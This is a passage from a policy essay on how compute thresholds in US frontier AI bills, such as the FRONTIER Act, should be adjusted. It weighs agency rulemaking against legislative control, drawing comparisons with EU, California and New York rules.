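If a developer trained a model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP and the Under Secretary concluded that it could help someone build a biological weapon, the Under Secretary would have a duty to set a threshold that covers such a model, but no power to do so. The same gap limits the government's emergency power. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a "frontier model" that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, but a model below the compute threshold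 doesn't count as a frontier model. Every increase in that threshold would therefore narrow the emergency power too.

A mistaken increase could also be hard to undo. Suppose the Under Secretary raised the threshold to 10^27 and then found that models at 3 × 10^26 were dangerous. To undo the increase, they would have to argue that repealing a regulation is different from lowering a threshold. A court might accept that argument, but the bill doesn't settle the question.

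The sponsors call the rulemaking authority "narrow", and there is a good case for keeping it so. Only Congress could lower the thresholds, so start-ups and their investors could rely on them. Commerce could still raise them if too many models were covered, which the growth forecasts suggest is a real problem. A regulation would take effect at least 180 days after publication. Since it could only release companies from their duties, the delay would merely keep them under those duties for longer. Such a delay is sensible when a rule brings companies under a law.

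Developers just above a threshold would benefit, while anyone relying on the law to keep up with more efficient training would lose out. States could not easily fill the gap, because the bill would displace their own frontier AI laws. If California's technology department recommended lowering the state's thresholds, the state might have no legal way to act on it.

It is also unclear who would do the technical work. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the bill creates the Under Secretary's office only through a definition. The earlier Great American AI Act draft authorised higher pay for technical experts and $100 million a year for three years. An understaffed office would probably find it easier to publish a brief statement every two years that no increase is needed than to study what models at each level of compute can do.

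An older federal bill, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), leaves the decision with Congress. The text in AGORA, a database of AI legislation, sets a threshold of 10^26 operations and has the Secretary of Commerce recommend changes to Congress at least every two years, based on models' dangerous capabilities. California chose a similar arrangement a year later.

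### Experts or legislators

The argument for letting experts adjust thresholds is that legislatures are slow and few legislators can judge how much difference a new training method makes. The Center for Data Innovation contrasts the European Commission's power to amend its threshold with SB 53, which "requires only annual reassessment".

The argument against letting an agency change a threshold is that deciding who must obey a law is a basic political choice. A legislator who votes to regulate five companies has not agreed to regulate eighty, and voters can't easily punish an agency for getting the number wrong. Companies and governments can also lobby an agency with less publicity than they would get before a floor vote. France and Germany's push in Brussels shows that the decision is still political when officials make it.

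There is little evidence so far that agencies change thresholds faster than legislatures. By December 2026 the Commission had been able to change its 10^25 threshold for more than two years and had not done so, while New York's legislators replaced theirs in about three months. Two cases prove very little, and leaving 10^25 alone may have been the right decision. But agencies have reasons to avoid a change, because any new number will anger somebody, and the old one has the legislature's authority.

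Legislators should decide whether a threshold follows the newest models or a fixed level of danger, because that depends on what the law is for. How much compute corresponds to that aim is a separate, technical question, and the answer will change every year. A legislature could, for instance, let an agency move the compute threshold anywhere between 10^25 and 10^27 FLOP, with six months' notice and a legislative veto. A university training models at 10^24 FLOP would then not need to track the agency's changes, while a laboratory at 5 × 10^25 would know that it might be covered one day.

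Replacing a compute threshold with a capability test is a bigger change than raising or lowering the threshold, because it changes what developers have to measure and which of them the law is likely to cover. California's procedure, in which a department proposes changes and legislators vote on them, seems worth the delay for a change this large.
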